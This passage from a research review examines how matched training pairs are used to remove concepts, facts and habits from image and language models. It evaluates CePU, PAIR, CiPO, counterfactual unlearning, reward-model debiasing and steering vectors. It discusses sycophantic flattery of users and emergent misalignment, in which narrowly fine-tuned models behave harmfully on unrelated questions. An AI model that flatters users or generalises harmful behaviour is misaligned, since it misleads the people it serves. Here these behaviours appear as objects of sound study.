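The older preference methods were at a disadvantage in this experiment because, unlike CePU, they weren't designed for models that generate images in a few steps. DUO might therefore preserve more faces on the ordinary Stable Diffusion model it was designed for.

Patel and colleagues also used different settings, reporting CePU with $\beta = 1{,}000$ and the other three with $\beta = 250$. With $\beta = 250$, CePU kept only 32.4% of the other faces after removing Jolie, about the same as AlignGuard. Matching $\beta$ isn't a fair comparison either, because CePU's loss measures a different kind of error and the same $\beta$ therefore has a different effect.

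It makes more sense to compare the methods when they have removed the same amount, and CePU does have an advantage by this standard. With $\beta = 500$, DUO kept 59.8% of the other faces, but the detector still recognised Jolie in 29.7% of her pictures. CePU kept 55.1% and left no recognisable pictures of her. But Patel and colleagues report no results for DUO with $\beta$ between 250 and 500, where it might have removed nearly all of Jolie with less damage to the other faces. CePU's advantage may therefore be smaller than the gap of 29 percentage points between the two methods.

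On the previous version of the model, DreamShaper-V7-LCM, CePU had little or no advantage over FADE in keeping other faces. FADE removed Jolie completely and kept 43.4% of the other faces. CePU with $\beta = 500$ kept the same share but left Jolie recognisable in 4.7% of her pictures. Both methods removed Pitt completely, and FADE kept 48.4% of the other faces while CePU kept 48.8%. But CePU changed pictures of anonymous people much less, with an LPIPS of about 0.02 compared with 0.08 for FADE.

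For nudity, Patel and colleagues tested the target and unrelated content, but not neighbouring concepts. On six sets of risky prompts, a detector counted 3,120 exposed body parts in pictures from the original DreamShaper-V8-LCM. Training reduced the count to 301 with DUO, 260 with DPO, 217 with AlignGuard and 130 with CePU. On 1,000 harmless prompts, CePU changed the pictures more than DUO did (LPIPS of 0.083 compared with 0.054). On SD-Turbo, another few-step model, the count fell from 876 to 98 with DUO and to 6 with CePU, and CePU also had a slightly lower LPIPS.

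These are strong results for removal, but after the experiment on faces, we would still want to count how often the model draws swimwear when asked to.

### What the pairs contributed to PAIR

PAIR's researchers also trained models without the clothed counterparts, which allows a more direct comparison. Their full results include FID and CLIP scores.

| Additional weights | Training target | Nudity remaining | Consistency | FID | CLIP score |
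|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Empty prompt | 12.00% | 74.78 | 20.89 | 25.08 |
| Ordinary | Clothed counterpart | 4.33% | 73.50 | 19.06 | 24.74 |
| PAIR's starting point | Empty prompt | 6.33% | 75.01 | 18.63 | 25.44 |
| PAIR's starting point | Clothed counterpart | 2.67% | 75.11 | 16.93 | 25.10 |

PAIR's starting point already uses the pairs, so only the two rows with ordinary weights compare training with pairs to training without them. In those rows, consistency was 1.28 points lower with the pairs.

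This fall could come entirely from the removal of nudity, rather than from any harm done by the counterparts. For nudity, consistency is the SSIM similarity between the edited model's picture and the original model's. The researchers measured it on the same prompts that test for nudity, so dressing a naked person lowers the score. Switching to the counterparts removed nudity from a further 7.7% of pictures. A drop of about 17 points in the similarity of each of those pictures would account for the whole fall.

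For the same reason, a method can get a high consistency score by removing little. SPM scored 80.69, the highest of any method in *Consistency-Preserving Concept Erasure via Unsafe–Safe Pairing and Directional Fisher-weighted Adaptation*, but left nudity in 25% of the pictures. We could separate damage from intended change by masking the person in both pictures and comparing only the background. We could also check the person's pose and face with separate detectors.

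On everyday captions, the counterparts improved FID and slightly lowered the CLIP score, with either set of weights.

These results don't show that the clothed picture has to match the naked one. The alternative was an empty prompt, so the comparison only tests having a clothed picture against having none. A picture of a different clothed person in another place might have worked as well. We could test this by training a model on the same pictures, shuffled so that each naked picture is paired with the wrong clothed one.

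The comparison with other methods leaves the same question open. AGE, the method by Bui and colleagues that searches for a replacement among text concepts, left nudity in 8.00% of the pictures and had a consistency of 71.33. PAIR did better on both measures, leaving nudity in 2.67% of the pictures with a consistency of 75.11. But PAIR trained a number of weights equal to about 0.05% of the model's total, while AGE trained nearly 95%, and training fewer weights may have limited the damage.

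People also preferred PAIR's pictures, picking it 49.2% of the time when they chose which of four methods best removed the concept and kept the rest (chance is 25%). GPT-5.2, a language model that can interpret images, picked it 74.0% of the time. Both judged pictures from prompts for the target, so their preferences are evidence of the quality of the replacement but not much evidence about neighbours.

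PAIR left Van Gogh's style in 1.00% of pictures, with a DINO similarity score of 83.56. SPM had a higher similarity score, 87.25, but left the style in 7.00% of pictures. Pictures in the style of Vermeer still looked right to the researchers, but a few examples can't replace a count over many painters, especially those whose styles are closest to Van Gogh's.

### Neighbours also suffer without pairs

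Many methods that don't train on matched pictures also damage neighbouring concepts. *Holistic Unlearning Benchmark* (2024) compares several of these methods and finds that none performs well on every task. The method that removed targets most thoroughly produced lower-quality images, while the two that best preserved image quality removed less.

In a case study, the researchers removed Pikachu, a yellow cartoon creature, and looked at how the edited models drew bananas. They concluded that removal affects any concept close to the target in CLIP's representation. A person choosing which concepts to test after removing Pikachu would probably list other cartoon characters and miss bananas, so the list should come from measured similarity as well as judgement.

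The supplement to the later version, *Holistic Unlearning Benchmark* (2025), has results for unsafe content, averaged over five repetitions. "Target" is the share of pictures that still contained the unsafe content. "Neighbours" is the benchmark's pinpoint-ness score, which measures how well the model still draws concepts close to the unsafe content.

| Method | Target (lower is better) | Neighbours (higher is better) |
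|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.647 | 0.589 |
| UCE | 0.604 | 0.550 |
| AC | 0.439 | 0.467 |
| ESD | 0.344 | 0.127 |
| SLD | 0.340 | 0.527 |
| SA | 0.330 | 0.102 |
| RECELER | 0.271 | 0.306 |

UCE preserved neighbouring concepts well because it removed hardly anything, so a neighbour score is hard to interpret without the removal rate. ESD and SLD removed almost the same amount, but ESD lost most of the neighbouring concepts, while SLD kept about nine tenths of the original neighbour score.

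SLD steers each image away from unsafe content during generation, without changing the model's weights. Its result suggests that this much can be removed without losing many neighbouring concepts, and that much of ESD's damage came from the way it changed the weights. SLD can't solve the problem for a published model, because users can switch the steering off, but its result is a useful standard for weight-editing methods.

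RECELER removed more than ESD and also preserved more neighbouring concepts. The loss caused by entanglement can therefore differ between methods that remove the same concept. The face experiment led to the same conclusion for methods that train on identical pairs. We can't compare the two sets of results to decide whether pairs help, because the models, targets and scores all differ.

### A plan for testing a matched-pair method

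To know whether matched pairs isolated a concept, a developer needs more than a comparison with the original model. The plan below targets nudity, but it would work for faces or objects with different prompts.

**Grade the neighbours by similarity.** Start with the neighbours listed when choosing the counterparts, then add any that CLIP finds similar to the target or that users are likely to ask for. For nudity, the list could look like this:

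| Similarity to nudity | Prompts |
|---|---|
| Very high | a woman in a bikini, a man in swimming trunks |
| High | a gymnast, a bare-shouldered portrait, a baby in a nappy |
| Moderate | a woman in a summer dress, a man in shorts |
| Low | a skier, a crowd in winter coats |
| None | a tractor, a bowl of fruit |

Borderline cases such as nude statues and medical photographs are best left off this list until someone decides whether they belong to the target. If the method has a retention term, half of each group can go in it and the other half can be kept for the test only. The difference between the halves will show how far protection spreads to concepts nobody protected.

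This test uses at least 300 pictures for each neighbour and excludes any neighbour that the original model draws badly. It divides each neighbour's recognition rate after removal by the original model's rate for that neighbour. If removal is clean, the ratio should be close to 1 in every group. A ratio that falls steadily as similarity to the removed concept increases suggests entanglement, while a low ratio for one distant concept suggests a confound. The results should include the worst neighbour's ratio as well as the average.

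**Build contrast sets around the concept.** Each set should contain a few prompts that differ in one detail, with the same starting noise, so that some ask for the target and others don't. Here is an example:

- a woman lying on a beach, naked (should change);
- a woman lying on a beach in a bikini (should stay);
- a woman lying on a beach in a wetsuit (should stay);
- a naked woman on a beach, mostly hidden by a towel (should change).

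A naked woman behind a towel shows less skin than a woman in a bikini, so the two cases separate nudity from bare skin. A model that has learned to avoid showing skin will fail on one or both.

A set counts as correct only if the model gets all four pictures right. This is demanding, since a model that gets each picture right 90% of the time, independently, will pass only $0.9^4 \approx 66\%$ of the sets. The original model should pass the two prompts about clothed women, because otherwise the set can't show whether the removal damaged the model's ability to draw them. Some sets should also use media and settings that never appear in the pairs, such as oil paintings or crowds.

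A control model can be trained on edits that leave the concept alone. Each control pair consists of a naked picture from the original training pairs and a version redrawn as "naked" instead of "dressed", after adding the same amount of noise. The redrawn picture is treated as preferred, and the prompts, loss and number of steps match those used for the real model. Both pictures in each pair show nudity, so neither is preferred for lacking it. If the control model still loses the ability to draw swimwear or changes the colours of its pictures, the likely causes are traces of editing or side effects of training. If it draws much less nudity than before, something other than the intended difference between naked and dressed is contributing to the removal.

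Another control is a model trained on the same naked and clothed pictures as the real one, but with the pairs shuffled. Comparing the two models measures what the matching contributes. This comparison requires adjusting $\beta$ so that both models leave about the same amount of nudity, because otherwise the one that removed less will tend to look better at preserving neighbouring concepts.

Suppose that the results are as follows. These numbers are invented.

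| Model | Nudity remaining | Swimwear kept | Dressed people kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 80% | 90% | 96% |
| Control, concept unchanged | 78% | 84% | 95% |
| Shuffled pairs | 5% | 55% | 88% |
| Matched pairs | 5% | 70% | 94% |

The model with matched pairs lost 20 points on swimwear. The control lost 6 points without learning anything about nudity, so roughly 14 of the 20 come from the removal, assuming the two effects add up. The model with shuffled pairs lost 35 points, so matching reduced the loss by 15.

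The remaining 14 points could come from a confound in the pairs or from entanglement inside the model. Adding ties that vary bare skin would help distinguish these causes. If the loss shrinks, the original pairs didn't contain enough evidence to separate skin from nudity. If it doesn't, the model probably uses the same features for both, and a better retention term or a different way of changing the weights is more likely to help than another round of editing.

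Each model in the table should be trained several times with different random seeds, because a 15-point benefit from matching would mean little if two runs on the same pairs could differ by 10 points.

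## Removing facts and habits from language models with matched pairs

Text looks easier to match than pictures, since we can change one word of a sentence and leave the rest alone. To remove the fact that a writer was born in Maine, we could pair "He was born in Maine" with "He was born in Ohio". But facts depend on one another, and the new birthplace may not fit the writer's school or his parents' address. A habit such as flattery is even harder to match, because it can run through a whole reply.

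### Replacing a fact with a false one

CiPO, the method of Li and colleagues, removes facts from reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer. Changing only the final answer isn't enough for such a model, because its reasoning can still contain the fact. The procedure works as follows:

1. Give the model a question and the true answer. Ask it for a plausible false answer that is no longer than the original and changes every fact in it.
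2. Present the false answer to the same model as true, and ask for reasoning that leads to it.
3. Train the model on these false texts in the ordinary way for a few epochs. Li and colleagues found that preference training was unstable without this warm-up.
4. Have the current model answer the question again. Treat its new answer as dispreferred and the prepared false text as preferred, update the model, and repeat.

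The preference loss is a variant of DPO called SimPO:

$$L = -\log\sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|y^+|}\log p_\theta(y^+) - \frac{\beta}{|y^-|}\log p_\theta(y^-) - \gamma\right)$$

Here $y^+$ is the false text, $y^-$ is the model's latest answer, $|y|$ is a text's length and $\gamma$ is the margin by which the false text's score should exceed the answer's. Unlike DPO, SimPO has no reference model. Li and colleagues consider this an advantage because a reference model would still contain the fact. They add a retention term and ordinary training on the false text, which also guards against likelihood displacement.

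Collecting new answers in every round matters because a model that stops giving the original answer may still reveal the fact in other words. When Li and colleagues used a fixed set of dispreferred answers, the model forgot much less.

CiPO's pairs are far from minimal. One question asks for the name of a male author born in Taipei on 15 April 1992. The original answer is Wei-Jun Chen, an invented author who writes about sustainability. The false version changes the name to Shun-Lin Kao, which was the only change needed, but it also changes his subject to leadership and gives him different books.

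Li and colleagues tested the method on 260 questions about real public figures, half on facts to forget and half on facts to keep. Another language model marked the answers and scored, from 0 to 1, how much of each forgotten fact remained in the reasoning.

| Model | Forgotten facts: correct answers | Forgotten facts: score in reasoning | Kept facts: correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-based, original | 80.0% | 0.79 | 79.1% |
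| Llama-based, after CiPO | 31.8% | 0.44 | 81.5% |
| Qwen-based, original | 82.2% | 0.87 | 77.8% |
| Qwen-based, after CiPO | 34.1% | 0.48 | 74.1% |

The edited models still answered about a third of the questions correctly, so the paper's claim that CiPO completely removes the knowledge is too strong. Accuracy on the kept facts barely changed, but the retention term trained the models on those same facts, so we can't tell how the editing affected unprotected facts. Patel and colleagues' results for protected dog breeds have the same limitation.

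General ability is a better test of that. Li and colleagues removed 1%, 5% or 10% of the data in a benchmark of invented authors. Accuracy on school arithmetic fell from 61.7% to between 56.2% and 60.7%, and accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, stayed within one percentage point of the original 51.9%.

The comparison with other methods is harder to trust. When removing 1% of the data, six of the seven other methods scored zero on arithmetic. The benchmark's starting model also scores zero on that test before any unlearning, so Li and colleagues replaced it with one they trained themselves. They say they used the replacement in every experiment, but the other methods' scores on the general tests look much like those of the original starting model.

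### Substitutes that contradict each other

Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Hidden Costs of Counterfactual Knowledge Training in LLM Unlearning*, are more pessimistic about false substitutes. They removed facts about 200 well-known people from two language models and compared methods by a "retain cost":

$$C_r = \frac{\text{fall in accuracy on facts to keep}}{\text{fall in accuracy on facts to forget}}$$

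The table gives accuracy for Llama-3-8B and, for both models, the ratio of loss on other facts to forgetting. A ratio of 0.5 means that the model lost half a point on other facts for every point of forgetting.

| Method | Trains the model towards | Facts to forget | Facts to keep | Cost, Llama | Cost, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | | 92.3% | 92.1% | | |
| GA | nothing specific | 46.8% | 79.3% | 0.28 | 0.45 |
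| NPO | nothing specific | 35.1% | 73.1% | 0.33 | 0.51 |
| Rejection tuning | refusals | 51.7% | 74.1% | 0.44 | 0.50 |
| DPO | refusals | 45.2% | 68.9% | 0.54 | 0.58 |
| DPO | false passages | 36.8% | 41.0% | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| AltPO | false answers | 28.1% | 52.8% | 0.61 | 0.71 |
| Counterfactual tuning | false passages | 62.4% | 53.2% | 1.30 | 1.60 |

The two DPO rows are the most informative about matched pairs. Both use the model's original description of the person as the dispreferred text, but the preferred text is a refusal in one and a false passage in the other. Training on false passages removed somewhat more of the target but did twice as much damage to other facts. As with images, the choice of counterpart affects what else the model loses.

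Ye and colleagues trace some of this damage to contradictions. Existing methods often generate each false passage separately, so one may say that Stephen King was born in Beijing and another that he was born in Tokyo. Contradictions can also be indirect, as when one passage gives him a new father and another gives him a new grandfather, but the two men can't be related.

To measure the effect on training, Ye and colleagues computed the gradient for each passage and the cosine similarity between every two gradients. If the cosine is negative, a training step on one passage partly undoes a step on the other. The cosine was negative for fewer than 10% of pairs of true passages, but for nearly half the pairs of false ones.

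They then made a consistent set. They listed a person's attributes, such as birthplace, education and family, and had a language model change them together, so that a birthplace of Beijing came with China as the country. The model then wrote 500 passages from this false profile, and an automatic check rejected any that departed from it. Almost no negative cosines remained, and the average cosine was 0.69. Some of that agreement may come from repeating one profile 500 times.

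Accuracy on the facts to forget fell to 37.6% with the consistent passages, compared with 48.8% with the contradictory ones. Accuracy on the facts to keep was about the same, at 56.6% and 57.2%. If we assume the same starting accuracy as in the table, the consistent passages lower the cost from 0.80 to 0.65, entirely because the model forgot more of the facts it was meant to forget.

Ye and colleagues also mixed the two sets and concluded that even a few contradictory passages spoil the result, because forgetting improved only when none remained. The improvement seems more gradual on their cost measure. With 90% consistent passages, the model forgot no more than before but kept 63.4% of the other facts, which gives a cost of 0.69. They used a single random seed, so these differences may be partly due to chance.

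Training on false substitutes also made the model hallucinate more. On HaluEval, a test of whether models make things up, the original Llama model avoided hallucination 70.8% of the time. The three methods with false substitutes reduced this to between 38.2% and 45.4%, while GA and NPO reduced it to about 66%. Training on refusals raised the score, though Ye and colleagues suspect this is because the model refused more questions in general.

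This looks like a confound in the pairs. The preferred text is always false and the dispreferred text always true, so a model can satisfy every pair by learning to prefer falsehoods. Making the false passages consistent can't correct this. Image pairs don't have the same problem, because a clothed woman isn't a false version of a naked one. A possible remedy is to add pairs about other people in which the true answer is preferred to an equally plausible false one, so that falsehood no longer predicts which text is preferred. Ye and colleagues didn't test this remedy or CiPO, whose retention term may provide some of the same protection.

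### Reducing a preference for flattery

Experiments on habits often begin with *preference models*, which score answers to train other models. If a preference model gives flattery high scores, a language model trained on those scores may learn to flatter. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) used counterfactual pairs to reduce the preference for five features: length, list formatting, jargon, vagueness and sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user).

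For testing, they made 100 pairs per feature, each with a plain answer and a version that had more of the feature. Both versions went through a language model, as in *RATE*, so that traces of rewriting would largely cancel. They then measured two things:

- **Skew** is how often the preference model picks the version with more of the feature.
- **Miscalibration** is how often its choice differs from the majority of three people.

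The training pairs were less closely matched. Bharadwaj and colleagues took ordinary pairs in which neither answer had the feature, added it to the rejected answer and left the chosen answer alone. For a question about exercise, the rejected answer might open with "You're absolutely right to ask". The two answers therefore differ in sycophancy and in whatever had already made the rejected one worse. A model that already ranks the better answer higher can get such a pair right without learning anything about sycophancy.

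They fine-tuned four reward models with 500 to 1,000 of these pairs for each feature. The table shows the changes in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Feature | Change in skew | Change in miscalibration |
|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 (−43.2 to −16.5) | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |
| Jargon | −25.8 (−39.1 to −12.5) | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| Length | −15.2 (−29.7 to −0.7) | −3.4 (−17.8 to 11.0) |
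| List formatting | −10.0 (−20.2 to 0.2) | +4.7 (−5.4 to 14.9) |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 (−22.8 to 6.9) | +3.8 (−11.0 to 18.7) |

The pairs clearly worked for vagueness and jargon. For sycophancy, the intervals include zero for both measures, so the experiment doesn't establish any effect. Before the training, the reward models already preferred sycophantic answers slightly less often than people did, so any reduction would move them further from human judgement. Whether that counts as damage depends on whether the developer wants to match people's preferences or discourage flattery even where people like it.

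The reward models' general accuracy, as measured by RewardBench, stayed essentially the same after training on one feature and fell by about 0.9% after joint training on length, jargon and vagueness. Bharadwaj and colleagues call RewardBench a coarse measure, and they didn't train a language model with the corrected reward models to see whether it would flatter less.

### Is sycophancy one habit or several?

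The weak result for sycophancy may be partly due to the pairs. The rewriting instruction was to validate the user's perspective and mirror their language, and the published example also includes praise for the user's "insightful question". Agreement and praise are different behaviours, and a model might represent them separately.

Researchers study this with steering vectors, which are directions in a model's *activations* (its internal numbers). To compute one, they collect texts with and without a behaviour, record the activations $h$ at one layer and subtract the averages:

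$$v = \text{average of } h(x^+) - \text{average of } h(x^-)$$

Adding a multiple of $v$ strengthens the behaviour, and subtracting it weakens the behaviour. Like SLD for images, this leaves the weights unchanged.

*Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) reports separate directions for three behaviours: agreeing with a false claim, agreeing with a true claim, and praising the user. In an example of the first, a user says that 18 − 12 is 5 and the model agrees, even though it can give the correct answer. The researchers varied the truth of the claim and the presence of praise independently. Pairs of naked and clothed people lack this independent variation.

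In Qwen3-30B, adding the direction for false agreement changed that behaviour by 16.6 percentage points, averaged over layers, while the largest change in the other two behaviours averaged 1.0 point. The effect was less selective in a smaller Llama model, where the direction for praise changed praise by 38.8 points and another behaviour by up to 7.9. In Qwen's early layers, the directions for true and false agreement were almost the same, with a cosine of 0.99, so suppressing false agreement there would risk suppressing justified agreement as well. By layer 25, the cosine had fallen to about 0.07.

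These experiments mostly increased flattery, because the models already rarely agreed with false claims or praised users. The experiments therefore show that the behaviours can change separately, but give less evidence about removing them. The tests of praise also used artificial examples. Vennemeyer and colleagues explain that a single "sycophancy" direction could still work in earlier research because a direction computed from mixed examples overlaps with each behaviour and can shift several of them together.

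Whether two behaviours are separate can also depend on the model. Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, compared giving in to a user's factual error with adopting a user's opinion. The directions for the two behaviours were similar in Gemma-3-12B (a cosine of 0.84) but nearly unrelated in Llama-3.1-8B (−0.11). Before too many replies became unclear, using the two directions separately in Llama reduced opinion sycophancy to 7% and factual sycophancy to 9%, compared with 14% and 11% for a combined direction.

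A developer who trains only on trivia questions might therefore remove flattery about opinions from one model but not from another. If the user is wrong in every trivia pair, a model can also satisfy the pairs by disagreeing with everyone. Adding pairs in which the user is right and the preferred reply agrees would rule that out. To cover praise as well, we could add pairs in which both replies give the same answer but the preferred one leaves out the compliment.

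### What else a direction captures

As with training pairs, averaging over many examples doesn't remove the effect of systematic differences between the two sides. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) uses about 50 pairs of prompts per behaviour, with the same prompt and template on both sides. Other pairs are much less closely matched. To find a direction for formality, Venkatesh and Kurapath contrast a request for a professional email about quarterly performance with a request to text a friend about the quarter. The two prompts also differ in genre and audience, so the direction could represent formality, genre or audience.

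A direction can even miss the intended concept almost entirely. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) studies models that decide whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it. When the models got a contradiction wrong, they nearly always answered "entailment", so the difference between their successes and failures was mostly a preference for one label. One version of the resulting direction reduced accuracy on true entailments to 44.2%.

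Image models have the same problem. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Text Embedding Interpolation for Continuous Image Steering* (2026) reports that steering along a direction for age also changed people's gender, and uses more balanced pairs to reduce this. The method for computing the direction also matters. In *SteeringSafety* (2025), two methods for suppressing the same kind of hallucination in a Llama model had opposite effects on another kind.

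### When a narrow difference changes behaviour broadly

In 2025, Betley and colleagues showed that a small difference in the training data can produce a large change in a model. They fine-tuned language models, including GPT-4o, to write code with security holes. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes how the models then behaved harmfully on general questions unrelated to code, which researchers call *emergent misalignment*. This didn't happen when Betley and colleagues trained models on secure code, or on insecure code presented as educational, so the models must have learned something from the context as well as from the code.

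Turner and colleagues later produced the same effect with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and advice on extreme sports. Epifano (2026) reports in *Correct, Don't Delete* that Turner's team needed to train only a tiny addition to one layer, which can shift that layer's output along a single direction.

A model could in principle learn to give bad medical advice and behave well otherwise. Epifano reports that Soligo, Turner and colleagues found such a narrow solution, but training reached it only when they added a KL penalty. The broad solution was more stable and more efficient. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) varied the learning rate during training to look for a narrower solution, but did not find one. Ordinary training also missed the intended solution in the toy example with nudity and skin.

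This suggests that training on pairs that differ in only one trait can still change the model's other behavior, and that something besides the pairs has to limit the change to that trait. As with images, DPO's built-in KL penalty may not be enough, so training probably needs a retention term too. For flattery, that term should cover friendly replies, justified agreement and advice on unrelated subjects.

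The evidence is indirect, because these studies instilled a trait instead of removing one. Zhang and colleagues discuss the possibility that some of the broad change comes from the model forgetting its earlier safety training, which removing flattery wouldn't necessarily cause. Broad generalisation could help if pairs about trivia also reduced flattery about poems and business plans. But removal can also spread too far. In *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment* (2025), training a model to stop refusing requests in one area also affected its behaviour in others.

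Researchers still disagree about why training on a narrow task affects a model's behavior beyond that task. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) notes that the measured rate of misalignment depends on the judge and the threshold. Confounds can also distort the results. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) paired safe and unsafe financial advice and found that about 40 safe examples seemed to correct a misaligned model. But the safe answers were much longer than the unsafe ones, and when the researchers matched the lengths, the rapid recovery largely disappeared.

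Epifano's experiments come closer to removal. He started with models that he had trained on bad medical advice, which gave misaligned answers 28.5% of the time on a set of general questions. He then trained them further on one of three sets of 1,712 examples, with answers of roughly similar length:

| Further training | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Correct answers to the same medical questions | 2.4% |
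| Correct answers to other medical questions | 2.5% |
| General chat | 14.9% |

Correct medical answers worked much better than general chat, but matching them to the questions from the original training made no measurable difference. When Epifano instead corrected the data before the harmful training, matching had at most a modest benefit. Replacing a quarter of the bad answers with correct answers to the same questions gave a rate of 19.5%, compared with 23.1% when he deleted them and added correct answers to new questions. A second set of runs showed a difference in the same direction but didn't settle whether it was real.

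This resembles the shuffled-pairs test proposed for images, except that Epifano trained only on good answers, without contrasting them with bad ones. His results therefore show that a broad trait can fade without matched examples, but not whether preference training would benefit from them. They also do not show whether the correct answers removed the trait or only suppressed it.
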